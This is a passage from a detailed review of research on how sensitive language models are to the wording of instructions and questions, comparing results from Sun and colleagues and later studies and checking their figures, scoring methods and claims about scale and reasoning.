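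For someone writing a single instruction, this variation can matter more than the average loss. When matching code to an English description, Flan-T5-11B averaged 83.6% over the observed phrasings, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and 72.9% over the ten student phrasings, with a standard deviation of 22.2. A standard deviation that large means that at least one of the ten scored below 57%, even if the best scored 100%.

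### Two datasets account for much of the loss

The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, for each dataset when Sun and colleagues replaced observed phrasings with unobserved ones. The results come from the July 2023 version of the study.

| Dataset | Flan-T5-3B | Flan-T5-11B | T0++ | Alpaca-7B | Alpaca-13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | −0.6 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −2.2 | −0.9 |
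| Winowhy (yes or no) | −16.3 | −15.9 | −38.7 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| VitaminC (multi-class) | 0.0 | +1.7 | +0.2 | −33.3 | −31.3 |
| Language identification (multi-class) | −7.1 | −7.3 | −1.4 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| Known unknowns (question answering) | −10.3 | −4.1 | +5.2 | −14.3 | −10.8 |
| Code description (question answering) | −3.9 | −10.7 | +0.2 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | +2.0 | −4.9 | +3.5 | +0.3 | +4.3 |

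Accuracy on MMLU hardly changes for any model except Alpaca-7B. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the students' general question-answering instructions happened to resemble the ones used in training.

In Winowhy, the model judges whether explanations of what a pronoun refers to are correct. T0++ scored 99.6% on it with observed phrasings and 60.9% with the students' phrasings. This drop accounts for 9.7 of the 11.4 points that T0++ lost on yes-or-no tasks. On the other three yes-or-no datasets, it lost an average of 2.3 points. The 99.6% is hard to believe, because the best of the other four models scored only 76.5%, and T0++ scored between 51% and 63% on the other yes-or-no tasks. Some quirk of the format or scoring may have given the answer away, in which case most of the 38.7-point drop isn't a loss of ability.

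VitaminC is a fact-checking dataset with three possible verdicts on a claim. Alpaca-7B's accuracy on it fell from 51.4% to 18.1%, which accounts for all of the model's 15.7-point loss on multi-class tasks, since its accuracy on the other multi-class dataset rose. Random guessing would get about a third right, so the lower score suggests that the students' instructions led the model towards a verdict that was usually wrong. The same instructions could work well, since Flan-T5-11B scored 80.2% with them, but their effect depended on what the model had been trained on.

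On average, new instructions harm classification the most, as Sun and colleagues write, but this result depends largely on Winowhy and VitaminC. Without them, the overall loss averaged over the five models would fall from 3.8 points to 1.8. T0++ would lose about 0.7 points, Alpaca-7B 1.7 and Alpaca-13B 1.5. The Flan-T5 models would still lose about 3 and 2 points, because they also do worse at identifying languages and on several question-answering tasks.

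Four of the five models lost between 4 and 14 points on known unknowns, the task of judging whether a question has a knowable answer. The student template that omits the answer options probably explains part of that loss.

Accuracy was lower with the students' unobserved phrasings in 49 of the 75 combinations of model and dataset, higher in 25 and unchanged in one. According to the abstract, unobserved phrasings "consistently" degrade performance, which is true of each model's overall average but not of every individual comparison.

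In the version under review at ICLR, Sun and colleagues mark the overall loss as statistically significant for every model except T0++. They used a paired t-test over datasets, which compares the average difference between the two kinds of phrasing with how much that difference varies from dataset to dataset. The result depends on what counts as a dataset. If MMLU counts as one, the 15 pairs of averages from the July version give a p-value of about 0.02 for Flan-T5-3B, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but 0.11 for Flan-T5-11B and both Alpaca models. If each of the 57 MMLU subjects counts as a dataset, as Sun and colleagues may have done, small losses on MMLU would be enough to reach significance. The losses on BIG-bench alone vary too much to firmly establish an average loss for most of the models.

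### Where the published figures disagree

Some of the study's headline numbers don't match its results. Both the July 2023 version and the version under review report an average loss of "over five points across models considered", but the five overall losses average 3.8 points. Leaving out MMLU raises this to 4.8. Only the two Alpaca models lost more than five points.

Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that Flan-T5-11B (also called Flan-T5 XXL) lost 6.9 points on average across benchmarks, but their results table gives 2.2. Weighting the four groups differently can't explain the gap, because the model's largest loss on any group is 3.4 points. Sun and colleagues may have taken the 6.9 from earlier experiments and forgotten to update it. The 2.2 is the better figure to cite, since the dataset results reproduce it to within 0.1.

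The accuracy results use only 160 of the 319 instructions that the students wrote. Some of the rest were presumably for tasks that Sun and colleagues later left out, or for summarisation and translation. The abstract gives "over 80 unique tasks", but the conclusion gives 75 and the accuracy results cover 71. The abstract of the version accepted at ICLR still gives 319 instructions and over 80 tasks.

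The reported results for question answering on BIG-bench have a smaller discrepancy. For Flan-T5-11B, the eight datasets average 65.7% with observed phrasings and 62.6% with unobserved ones, but the summary table lists 67.9% and 64.6%. The loss is about three points in both cases.

### Summaries and translations

All the results so far come from rank scoring. For the ICLR version, Sun and colleagues also had the models summarize news articles (CNN/DM and XSum) and media interviews (MediaSum), and translate from French to German. They scored summaries with ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of consecutive words a summary shares with a reference summary, and translations with BLEU, which also measures overlap with a reference. Both scores run from 0 to 100 here.

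| Model | CNN/DM | XSum | MediaSum | French to German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5-3B | −9.1 | −0.4 | −5.4 | −0.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | −1.6 | −0.3 | −4.2 | −0.2 |
| T0++ | −0.1 | −0.1 | −2.4 | not tested |
| Alpaca-7B | −2.4 | −4.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Alpaca-13B | −3.3 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +1.4 |

The scores fell in 18 of the 19 comparisons, more consistently than accuracy did. Most of the falls were small, though, and several were well within the variation between phrasings. In the body of the paper, Sun and colleagues report only the results for Flan-T5-3B and Alpaca-7B, which they call representative. But Flan-T5-3B's 9.1-point fall on CNN/DM is nearly three times the next largest on that dataset.

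It's also unclear whether the summaries got worse. Sun and colleagues computed a second score, BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare the meaning of the words in two texts. For these five models, it never fell by more than 0.3 points, and for Alpaca-7B on XSum, it rose by 1.0 while ROUGE-2 fell by 4.1. Nearly all the BERTScores lie between 92 and 96, so the measure may be too coarse to detect a real decline. Alternatively, the new instructions may have changed the summaries' length or style, so that they shared fewer word pairs with the reference even if they were just as good.

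Sun and colleagues excluded any example of 512 tokens or more, counting the instruction. This left 61.5% of the XSum test set, 17.6% of CNN/DM and 4.0% of MediaSum. The MediaSum results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle interviews of ordinary length.

### Does a larger model lose less?

Flan-T5 comes in five sizes that share a training collection, so comparing them isolates the effect of scale fairly well. The table gives the change in accuracy for each group of tasks, calculated from the dataset results in the July 2023 version. A few entries differ slightly from the published group averages.

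| Parameters | MMLU | Question answering | Yes or no | Multi-class | Average of the four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 million | +0.2 | +3.1 | +5.7 | −4.1 | +1.2 |
| 250 million | −0.3 | −2.0 | +1.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| 780 million | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.5 | −21.4 | −6.2 |
| 3 billion | −0.6 | −2.8 | −5.4 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| 11 billion | −0.5 | −3.1 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.1 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the gap between observed and unobserved phrasings doesn't shrink as models get larger, at least up to 11 billion parameters. The table supports this, but the smallest models are a poor baseline because their accuracy is already close to chance and has little room to fall. With observed phrasings, the 80-million-parameter model scored 29.4% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, and 50.0% on yes-or-no tasks, where guessing gets about half.

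The outlier at 780 million parameters comes from VitaminC again. That model scored 72.6% with observed phrasings and 36.4% with the students', while the next size up scored 78.6% with both. The standard deviation over the ten student phrasings was only 0.8, so all ten failed to about the same degree. If the model were reacting to differences in wording, its scores should have varied more, so the cause is more likely something the ten shared, such as how they presented the options. Without VitaminC, the three largest models would lose about 2.5, 4.0 and 3.2 points on average, in order of size, with no clear trend.

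Better pretraining didn't reliably narrow the gap between observed and unobserved phrasings either. Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA and Llama 2 on the Alpaca data with the same settings. Llama 2 was pretrained on about 40% more data, and the resulting model was more accurate in all six categories tested. The gap narrowed on MMLU, yes-or-no tasks and summarisation, but widened on question answering, multi-class tasks and translation. None of these experiments used models with more than 13 billion parameters, so they don't show what happens in the much larger models released since.

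### Adding solved examples to the prompt

Solved examples in the prompt should make the wording of the instruction matter less, but the two versions of the study describe their effect differently. In the July 2023 version, Sun and colleagues tested Flan-T5 with one example, always the first record in the dataset. They reported in the main text that the example slightly reduced sensitivity to unobserved phrasings, but in the appendix that the gap narrowed significantly. The version under review adds runs with three examples and with Alpaca-7B, and emphasises that the benefit is unstable.

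The review version gives these figures for MMLU. The gap is accuracy on observed instructions minus accuracy on unobserved ones, and the standard deviation is the one reported with the model's average accuracy.

| Examples in the prompt | Flan-T5-3B: gap | Flan-T5-3B: standard deviation | Alpaca-7B: gap | Alpaca-7B: standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
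| One | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Three | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

The gap narrows, but for both models the standard deviation roughly triples with three examples. When Sun and colleagues repeated the three-example run for Alpaca-7B ten more times with randomly chosen examples, the standard deviation rose further, from 3.9 to 5.8. A user who adds examples to reduce the effect of wording may then have to choose those examples carefully.

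MMLU also had the least to gain from an example, since its gap was small from the start. On BIG-bench, the dataset results in the July version don't support even a slight improvement for the two largest Flan-T5 models. For tasks tested both with and without an example, adding one raised the average loss over the three BIG-bench groups from 3.9 to 4.6 points for Flan-T5-3B and from 2.6 to 3.2 for Flan-T5-11B. On a logical deduction task, the standard deviation over the student phrasings rose from about 1 point to more than 10 for both models. An example did help in some cases. It nearly eliminated the 780-million-parameter model's 36-point loss on VitaminC, which suggests that the model could already do the task.

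### Two related studies

Two other studies from the period are often cited for the same result. Both support Sun and colleagues' finding that an unfamiliar instruction can hurt performance, but neither tests a plain rewording without examples, so they can't confirm the size of the loss.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, trained T5 models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on 1,462 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, whose instructions are paragraph-length definitions like the guidelines given to paid annotators. The researchers then altered the definitions of 119 English test tasks, for example by deleting words or changing their order, and tested the 3-billion-parameter model with and without two solved examples. The table averages that model's results over the six task categories scored by exact match.

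| Definition given to the 3-billion-parameter model | No examples | Two examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 39.8% | 52.6% |
| Sentences reordered | 38.2% | 51.7% |
| Five to ten words deleted | 34.4% | 51.5% |
| All words shuffled | 12.2% | 49.1% |
| Definition of a different task | close to 0% | 40.1% |

When given examples, the model hardly needed a readable definition. Gu and colleagues go further, saying that a random definition with examples mostly outperforms a correct definition alone. In these six categories, the two average about the same, at 40.1% and 39.8%, and each is ahead in three. Without examples, accuracy collapsed when the definition was wrong, partly because exact match gives no credit for the wrong kind of answer. Rank scoring would have limited the model to the listed options, so it would have scored roughly at chance.

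Gu and colleagues tested rephrasing separately from shuffling words and swapping definitions. For each of 23 tasks, three graduate students wrote new definitions, and two checkers confirmed that each was valid and different enough from the original. Averaged over 12 categories, the new definitions lowered the smaller model's score by about 0.6 points and the larger model's by about 0.8. Scores in individual categories changed more, with some rising and others falling. On textual entailment, for instance, the smaller model's score rose from 44.8% to 52.7%.

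All the prompts in that experiment included solved examples, so it can't show how much rephrasing lowers accuracy in zero-shot use. Sun and colleagues say Gu and colleagues found models "quite sensitive when used zero-shot", but this evidence comes from the damaged definitions. The original definitions belong to test tasks, so they were absent from training too. One would therefore expect a small difference between the original and rephrased wordings, although the originals share the collection's house style.

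Gu and colleagues ran one zero-shot test with natural instructions. They gave the models short prompts, averaging about 11 words, for 24 tasks from a different dataset. Many scores were very low. The smaller model got 0.8% on turning singular nouns into plurals, and the larger one got 55.0%. But the researchers didn't try paragraph-length definitions on the same tasks, so the effect of short instructions can't be separated from the difficulty of the tasks.

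That problem also affects any comparison in which the familiar and unfamiliar instructions come with different inputs. *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models* (Ni, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) addressed it by giving six models the same sentences, with the task posed in two forms. The task was to identify the relationship between two named entities, such as a person and an organisation. The "seen" form was a multiple-choice question with options like "[Richard Gage] is the employee of [American Institute of Architects]". The "unseen" form asked the model to classify the relationship, with labels like "per:employee_of". Each form had four phrasings.

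Averaged over four datasets, all six models did worse with the unseen form, losing from about 3 F1 points (Flan-T5-3B) to about 10 (Flan-T5-11B). The unseen form did better in 6 of the 24 model-dataset combinations, although Ni and colleagues summarise the results as all models performing worse. Flan-T5-3B gained 4.1 points on one dataset and 3.2 on another, and T0++ gained 15.0 on a third. Three of the four datasets are versions of the same one with corrected labels, so they aren't independent tests.

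Keeping the sentences fixed makes the comparison fairer, but the two forms differ in far more than wording, since the first has options in plain English and the second has database-style codes. People might also find the first easier. "Seen" here means the models had been trained on question answering in general, so even the seen phrasings could be unobserved in Sun and colleagues' sense. The losses of 3 to 10 points therefore measure the effect of an unfamiliar task format and shouldn't be counted as evidence on rephrasing.

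The variation among the four phrasings within each form is closer to a test of rephrasing. For Flan-T5-11B, the standard deviation was 0.1 to 1.3 points for the seen form and 2.4 to 3.8 for the unseen one. Flan-T5-3B and T0++ showed the same pattern more weakly, though for T0++ the two standard deviations were equal on one dataset. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that accuracy varies more when the instructions are unfamiliar. Results for the other three models, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-7B and WizardLM-13B, were mixed, and many of their scores were too low for the variation to mean much.

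## Are larger and newer models still sensitive to wording?

Newer models are still sensitive to wording, but this is easier to see in their answers to individual questions than in their average scores. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reworded factual questions that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, had answered correctly. GPT-5 got between 4.5% and 9.9% of the reworded questions wrong, depending on the dataset and on which program reworded them. Larger models tend to be more consistent than smaller ones, but there are exceptions, and on some measures size makes no difference.

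### Testing models whose training data is secret

Researchers can't repeat Sun and colleagues' comparison of observed and unobserved phrasings on most later models, because developers keep the instruction data secret. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-5 was trained on a particular wording, so outsiders can't calculate how much accuracy it loses on wordings absent from its training data. They can still collect several valid phrasings of an instruction and measure how much the answers vary among them.

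If a model performs equally well on ten phrasings of a task, its developers may have made it robust to rewording in general, or they may have trained it on those phrasings or similar ones. The test is weaker because it can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference appears only when someone words a request unusually.

Well-known benchmarks have been on the web for years and probably ended up in many training sets, so their original wording can partly stand in for phrasing the model saw in training. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) compared original multiple-choice questions with rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, scored 78.5% on the original general-knowledge questions, 77.0% on Gemini's versions and 79.2% on Claude's. In maths, it scored 59.7% on the originals, 53.8% on Gemini's versions and 58.2% on Claude's. The original wording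 had no clear advantage in general knowledge and a modest one in maths. The advantage in maths may not come from familiarity, because a rewrite can also make a problem harder to follow.

Newer tests also tend to reword a different part of the prompt. Sun and colleagues reworded only the instruction, while Choi rewords only the question. Other researchers reword the whole message, which is how people use chat models. The effects below therefore can't be compared directly with the losses of 2.2 to 5.6 points on unobserved instructions.

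### The large studies of 2024

Mizrahi and colleagues found that rewording instructions changed the ranking of 20 models. This can only happen if a wording that helps one model hurts another, or at least helps it less. They recommend measuring a model's robustness by averaging its performance over a large collection of phrasings, and choosing a model for a product by comparing each candidate's performance on its best phrasing.

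These measures can favour different models. Suppose one model scores 80% under one phrasing and 50% under nine others, while a second scores 70% under all ten. The first model scores higher if each is judged by its best phrasing, but its average is 53%, compared with 70% for the second. Judging by the best phrasing is reasonable for a company that will test its prompt and then keep it, but it doesn't show other users how sensitive a model is to wording.

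*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT and six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on ten paraphrases of each query in TinyAlpacaEval, a small set of open-ended requests. An evaluator model estimated the probability that each answer was better than a reference model's. For Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, the gap between the best and worst wording was about 45 points. Larger models did better on average, but the gap didn't narrow.

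Cao and colleagues calculated the 45-point gap by finding the best and worst wording separately for each query and then averaging across queries. The gap therefore doesn't mean that one style of prompt scored 45 points higher than another. Because it compares the best and worst of eleven results, it also includes any randomness in the model's writing or in the evaluator's judgement.

*Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities* (2024), a third study from the same year, tests which kinds of rewording matter, using five models and 120 tasks. It groups the changes into types such as morphology (the form of a word), vocabulary and syntax. It appeared in June 2024, so it covers no newer models. Wahle's doctoral thesis, *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2025), reprints the study and reports average gains from reworded instructions of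 6.4% in writing titles, 6.3% in summarisation and 6.0% in completing texts.

Gains like these don't necessarily mean that a given type of rewording helps. The 2024 study calculates the median gain only from paraphrases that beat the original prompt, and the median loss only from those that did worse. Even if rewording moved scores up and down at random, every type would show both a gain and a loss. If the thesis figures were calculated the same way, they show how much scores can vary, and a user who reworded a prompt once couldn't expect to gain 6%.

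An example from the study also shows how the scoring can magnify a small change. The model apparently had to write a title for a review of cat food, and judging by the scores, the reference title was "Great Value". With the original prompt it wrote "Good Value Cat Food", which has a ROUGE-L score of 0.33. With several paraphrases it wrote "Great Value Cat Food", which scores 0.67. Changing one word doubled the score, though few readers would care which title they got. A deliberately wrong paraphrase, included for comparison, produced the same title as the original prompt.

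### Small changes in accuracy, many changed answers

Choi's figures for Llama-3.1-8B show how much individual answers can change without a matching change in average accuracy. He asked the model each question in three wordings, with the answer options in eight orders for each wording. He counted the model as perfectly correct on a wording only if it chose the right option in all eight orders.

| | General knowledge | Maths |
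| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions tested | 13,068 | 18,542 |
| Largest difference in average accuracy between wordings | 2.2 points | 5.9 points |
| Questions on which the model was perfectly correct under some wordings but not all | 24% | 39% |

The last row exaggerates what a user would notice, because one slip in eight orders is enough to change a question's status. Still, accuracy can differ by only 2.2 points even when a quarter of the questions change, because most of the changes cancel out.

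Yu and colleagues measured more directly how often rewording changes a model's answers, and they tested newer models. They trained a small language model to reword factual questions so that another model would answer them wrongly, and used DeepSeek-V3 to check that the rewordings kept the original meaning. For questions a model had answered correctly in their original wording, they counted how often it failed on one rewording and how often it failed on at least one of five. The table covers six of their eight models.

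| Model | SimpleQuestions: one rewording | SimpleQuestions: any of five | TruthfulQA: one rewording | TruthfulQA: any of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 73.7% | 45.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 48.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

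Ordinary rewordings cause fewer errors than those from a model trained to cause them, but the difference seems smaller than one would expect. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-3B failed on 32.9% of questions when an untrained copy of itself reworded them, and on 48.0% when the trained copy did. But only 65% of the untrained copy's rewordings passed the meaning check, compared with 87% of the trained copy's, and a rewording that didn't pass couldn't count as a failure. Among rewordings that passed, the failure rate was therefore roughly 51% before training and 55% after. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives a larger difference, 53% and 63%.

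Qwen3-8B was also sensitive to wording in a separate test. DeepSeek-V3 wrote eight ordinary rewordings of each SimpleQuestions item, and Qwen3-8B answered 21.6% of the reworded items correctly on average. It got 42.0% of the questions right under at least one wording but only 5.7% under all of them, a local span of 36 points. With the specially trained rewordings, the span was 32 points.

The larger problem with the failure rates is that they leave out questions that changed from wrong to right. Yu and colleagues start only from questions that the model got right, so the rates don't measure the overall loss of accuracy. Lucky first answers also count as knowledge that the model then failed to use. The three Qwen2.5 models first answered only 21% to 26% of the SimpleQuestions items correctly, while GPT-5 answered 55%, so lucky answers may well make up a larger share of the weaker models' correct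 answers. GPT-5's advantage in the table could come partly from guessing less often.

### A medical study and a study of prompt style

Recent papers don't always test recent models. Alkaeed's healthcare study appeared in June 2026, but it tests GPT-3.5, Llama 3, a medical version of Llama 3, and two models from 2019 (BioBERT and ClinicalBERT). On 100 medical exam questions, replacing medical terms lowered GPT-3.5's response rate from 99.2% to 96.1%, and changing the sentence structure lowered it to 94.2%. The other models' rates fell by similar amounts.

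Alkaeed describes a fall from 98–99% to 94–95% as a loss of accuracy, but the numbers correspond to the response rate, which he defines as the share of valid responses. A valid response can still be wrong. In one worked example, however, he marks a wrong diagnosis as a failure on the same measure, so it isn't clear what the rate counts. At least one of his synonyms also changed the meaning. The study is weak evidence for his warning that minor rephrasing makes medical models unsafe, and it provides no evidence about models from 2026.

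In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a newer model and far more data. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash produce ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions for tasks like coding, puzzle solving and creative writing. Alibaba's Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. In a follow-up experiment, the standard deviation of scores on the unimproved prompts ranged from 8.7 points for health questions to 14.2 for logic puzzles.

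Only some of this variation can come from rephrasing. The ten variants were two each of five kinds:

- a paraphrase with the same meaning;
- the instruction surrounded by irrelevant background;
- a change of style, for example to legal or casual language;
- a vaguer version, with words like "roughly" and "if applicable";
- a version with typing errors and irregular spacing.

Only the paraphrases and changes of style are rephrasings in the ordinary sense. A vaguer instruction allows different answers, and irrelevant text and typing errors test other weaknesses. The scoring also encouraged a wide spread. Grok-4-fast was given all eleven answers together and told to use the full scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences, so almost equally good answers would still have received different scores.

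Xie and colleagues also report a "scaling law", but it compares instructions answered by a single model, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would be less sensitive. Instructions with a higher average score had a lower standard deviation across their eleven versions, and the standard deviation accounted for 70% of the variance in average scores. Much of this follows from arithmetic. If ten answers score 93 and one scores 30, the bad answer lowers the average to 87 and raises the standard deviation from zero to 18. When an instruction's answers all score close to 100, the scores can't vary much.

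### Four models from 2026

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 2026 models as a check on a study of another subject. Their prompts describe a person or animal at little risk and an object about to be damaged, and ask which to deal with first. In one, it starts to rain on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The researchers measured how often a model chose the dog. Neither choice is strictly right or wrong, so the test measures changes in the models' decisions rather than in their accuracy.

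Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, under instructions to keep every fact and both options. Two other models judged whether the meaning and constraints were the same, whether the English was natural, and whether the wording had really changed. The researchers dropped any rewrite that either judge objected to on any point, which left 262. They also read 50 of the rewrites and found no change in meaning. This check is more careful than vector similarity, and it also guards against near-copies.

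Four models each answered every rewrite four times. DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 are general language models. The fourth, Jev 1.13, chooses between listed options instead of writing text.

| Model | Chose the person or animal, original wording | Change after rewording | 95% interval for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | −3.0 points | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | +2.1 points | −4.8 to +9.1 |
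| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | −1.1 points | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | −5.6 points | −22.3 to +9.8 |

All four intervals include zero, and so do four more for the share of prompts on which a model chose the person or animal at least once. Li and colleagues say they detected no reliable shift, but that other rewordings could still have an effect. The intervals are also all wide enough to include a shift of 3 or 4 points, about the size of Sun and colleagues' average loss on older models.

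The test also can't detect changes that cancel out. GLM 5.3 Flash chose the person or animal at least once on 40.1% of the prompts under each wording, but not necessarily on the same prompts. So the result doesn't contradict the changed answers that Yu and colleagues found in GPT-5. They counted individual failures rather than averaging over many decisions, and they used different models and tasks.

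Li and colleagues repeated every prompt and found that these models' choices vary even when the wording stays the same. In four runs of each original prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each switched between the two choices at least once on 35% to 38% of the prompts. If the researchers had run each wording only once and counted changed decisions, they would have mistaken much of this variation for an effect of the rewording.

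Rewording may matter in the middle of a conversation. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues took conversations in which a model had already stated that the object was at greater risk, and paraphrased that statement before asking for a decision. The share of decisions in favour of the object fell from 97.1% to 91.4% for dots3-note-prev, but only from 39.8% to 38.8% for Qwen3.5-27B. They used the paraphrases as a control for a different edit and don't give an interval for the effect of paraphrasing, so it may be due to chance.

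### What happens as models get larger

Cao and colleagues found that scale didn't improve robustness, while Choi concludes that robustness generally increases with size. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the same improvement affects their measures of robustness differently. For example, suppose two models are tested on 100 questions, and each model gets each question right under all of the wordings, half of them, or none.

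| | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 30 | 60 |
| Right under half the wordings | 40 | 40 |
| Always wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Right under every wording | 30% | 60% |
| Local span | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Local variance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Local variance on solvable questions | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The larger model is more accurate and has a better worst case. Its local span and local variance are identical to the smaller model's, so by those measures it is no more robust. If the calculation leaves out questions that a model can never answer, the larger model looks more robust. A researcher could therefore accurately report either conclusion about robustness, depending on the measure.

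For each question, Choi takes the standard deviation of the model's accuracy over the three wordings, then averages these standard deviations over all questions. He reports the negative logarithm of the average, so a higher score means more consistency. The table shows his scores converted back into average standard deviations, in points, which are easier to interpret.

| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: standard deviation | Maths: accuracy | Maths: standard deviation |
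| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 22.0 | 73.8% | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.9% | 10.7 | 86.3% | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.2% | 10.4 | 93.4% | 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% | 15.8 | 34.4% | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.5% | 11.5 | 89.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% | 13.9 | 94.2% | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 86.6% | 11.4 | 93.5% | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% | 9.6 | 91.5% | 4.7 |
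| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6% | 9.3 | 95.9% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 86.1% | 9.9 | 94.1% | 5.5 |

Within each family, the larger model varies less with wording in every comparison except Qwen3 in maths. But the largest improvement, from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, is inflated because Choi built the benchmark from questions on which the 8B model had been inconsistent. The other families show smaller improvements in general knowledge, from 15.8 to 11.5 points and from 13.9 to 11.4. Between Llama 70B and 405B, variation barely changed in general knowledge but fell in maths.

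The figures for Claude and Gemini have a bias in the opposite direction. These two models wrote the rewordings, with the correct answers in front of them, so each was later tested partly on questions in its own words. That may have contributed to Claude's first place in both columns. (Choi also ranks Gemini second for consistency in maths, but by his scores it is fourth, behind Qwen3 4B and DeepSeek-R1.)

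A model's score has less room to vary across wordings when its accuracy is high or low. Most of the models in the table with low standard deviations in maths get over 90% of the answers right. Mistral 7B appears much more consistent in maths than Llama 3.1 8B, partly because it gets only about a third of the questions right and fails many of the rest under every wording.

Yu and colleagues' results also depend on the measure. On SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 failed more often than the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B on a single rewording (39.8% compared with 34.6%), but it was less likely to fail at least once across five rewordings (51.4% compared with 71.2%). If DeepSeek-V3's failures were independent across rewordings, it would have failed at least once on 92% of questions. Its failures are instead concentrated on about half of the questions, where it fails under most of the rewordings. It answered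 those questions correctly in their original form, so the original wording may have had a real advantage, as an observed phrasing would, but lucky first answers could produce a similar pattern.

Size also made no consistent difference among the Qwen2.5 models on TruthfulQA, where the failure rate on one rewording was 48.0% at 3 billion parameters and 48.4% at 32 billion. GPT-5 was far more consistent than all the others, but this doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the model's size and its training also differs from theirs.

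### Does reasoning before answering help?

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a fairer comparison, because DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained model and trained R1 to reason at length before answering. In Yu and colleagues' tests with the rewordings in the table above, R1 failed slightly less often than V3 on SimpleQuestions, about equally often on TruthfulQA, and more often on PopQA (49.8% compared with 46.3%). These datasets test factual recall, and reasoning can't supply a fact that the model fails to recall. On Choi's maths questions, R1 varied less than Llama 3.1 405B even though it was slightly less accurate. This is consistent with reasoning helping more when the model has to work out the answer.

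More reasoning can also make answers more stable when the wording stays the same. Li and colleagues ran their original prompts four times at each of several thinking settings. The table gives the share of prompts on which a model never switched between the two choices.

| Model | Least thinking | Most thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9% | 89.8% |
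| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62.5% | 81.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.9% | 84.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.9% | 83.9% |

Part of the increase is automatic, because the models chose the person or animal less often with more thinking, and a model that almost always makes the same choice has fewer chances to switch. The rest may be a real reduction in randomness. Li and colleagues ran the rewording test only at the lowest setting and without GPT-5.6 Sol, so their results don't show whether these models handle rewording better at the higher settings.

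## How much of the measured sensitivity comes from scoring and test design?

A faulty test can make a model look sensitive to wording. The scoring program may reject a right answer because the model worded it differently, a supposed paraphrase may ask for something else, or the test may have too few questions to tell a real difference from chance. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, conclude that the sensitivity reported in earlier work is largely an artifact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy on several benchmarks, but much less for the answers to individual questions.

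### Judging answers by meaning

Hua and colleagues tested four models with public weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all from 2024 or early 2025. They wrote 12 templates per benchmark with GPT-4o. Three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) shared one set of templates. NarrativeQA (questions about a story), MATH and SimpleQA (short factual questions) each had their own set.

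They scored most of the answers in two ways. The conventional method was rank scoring for multiple choice, word overlap for NarrativeQA, and, for MATH, a program that extracts the final expression and checks whether it is equivalent to the reference. The alternative was to give Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and have it judge whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

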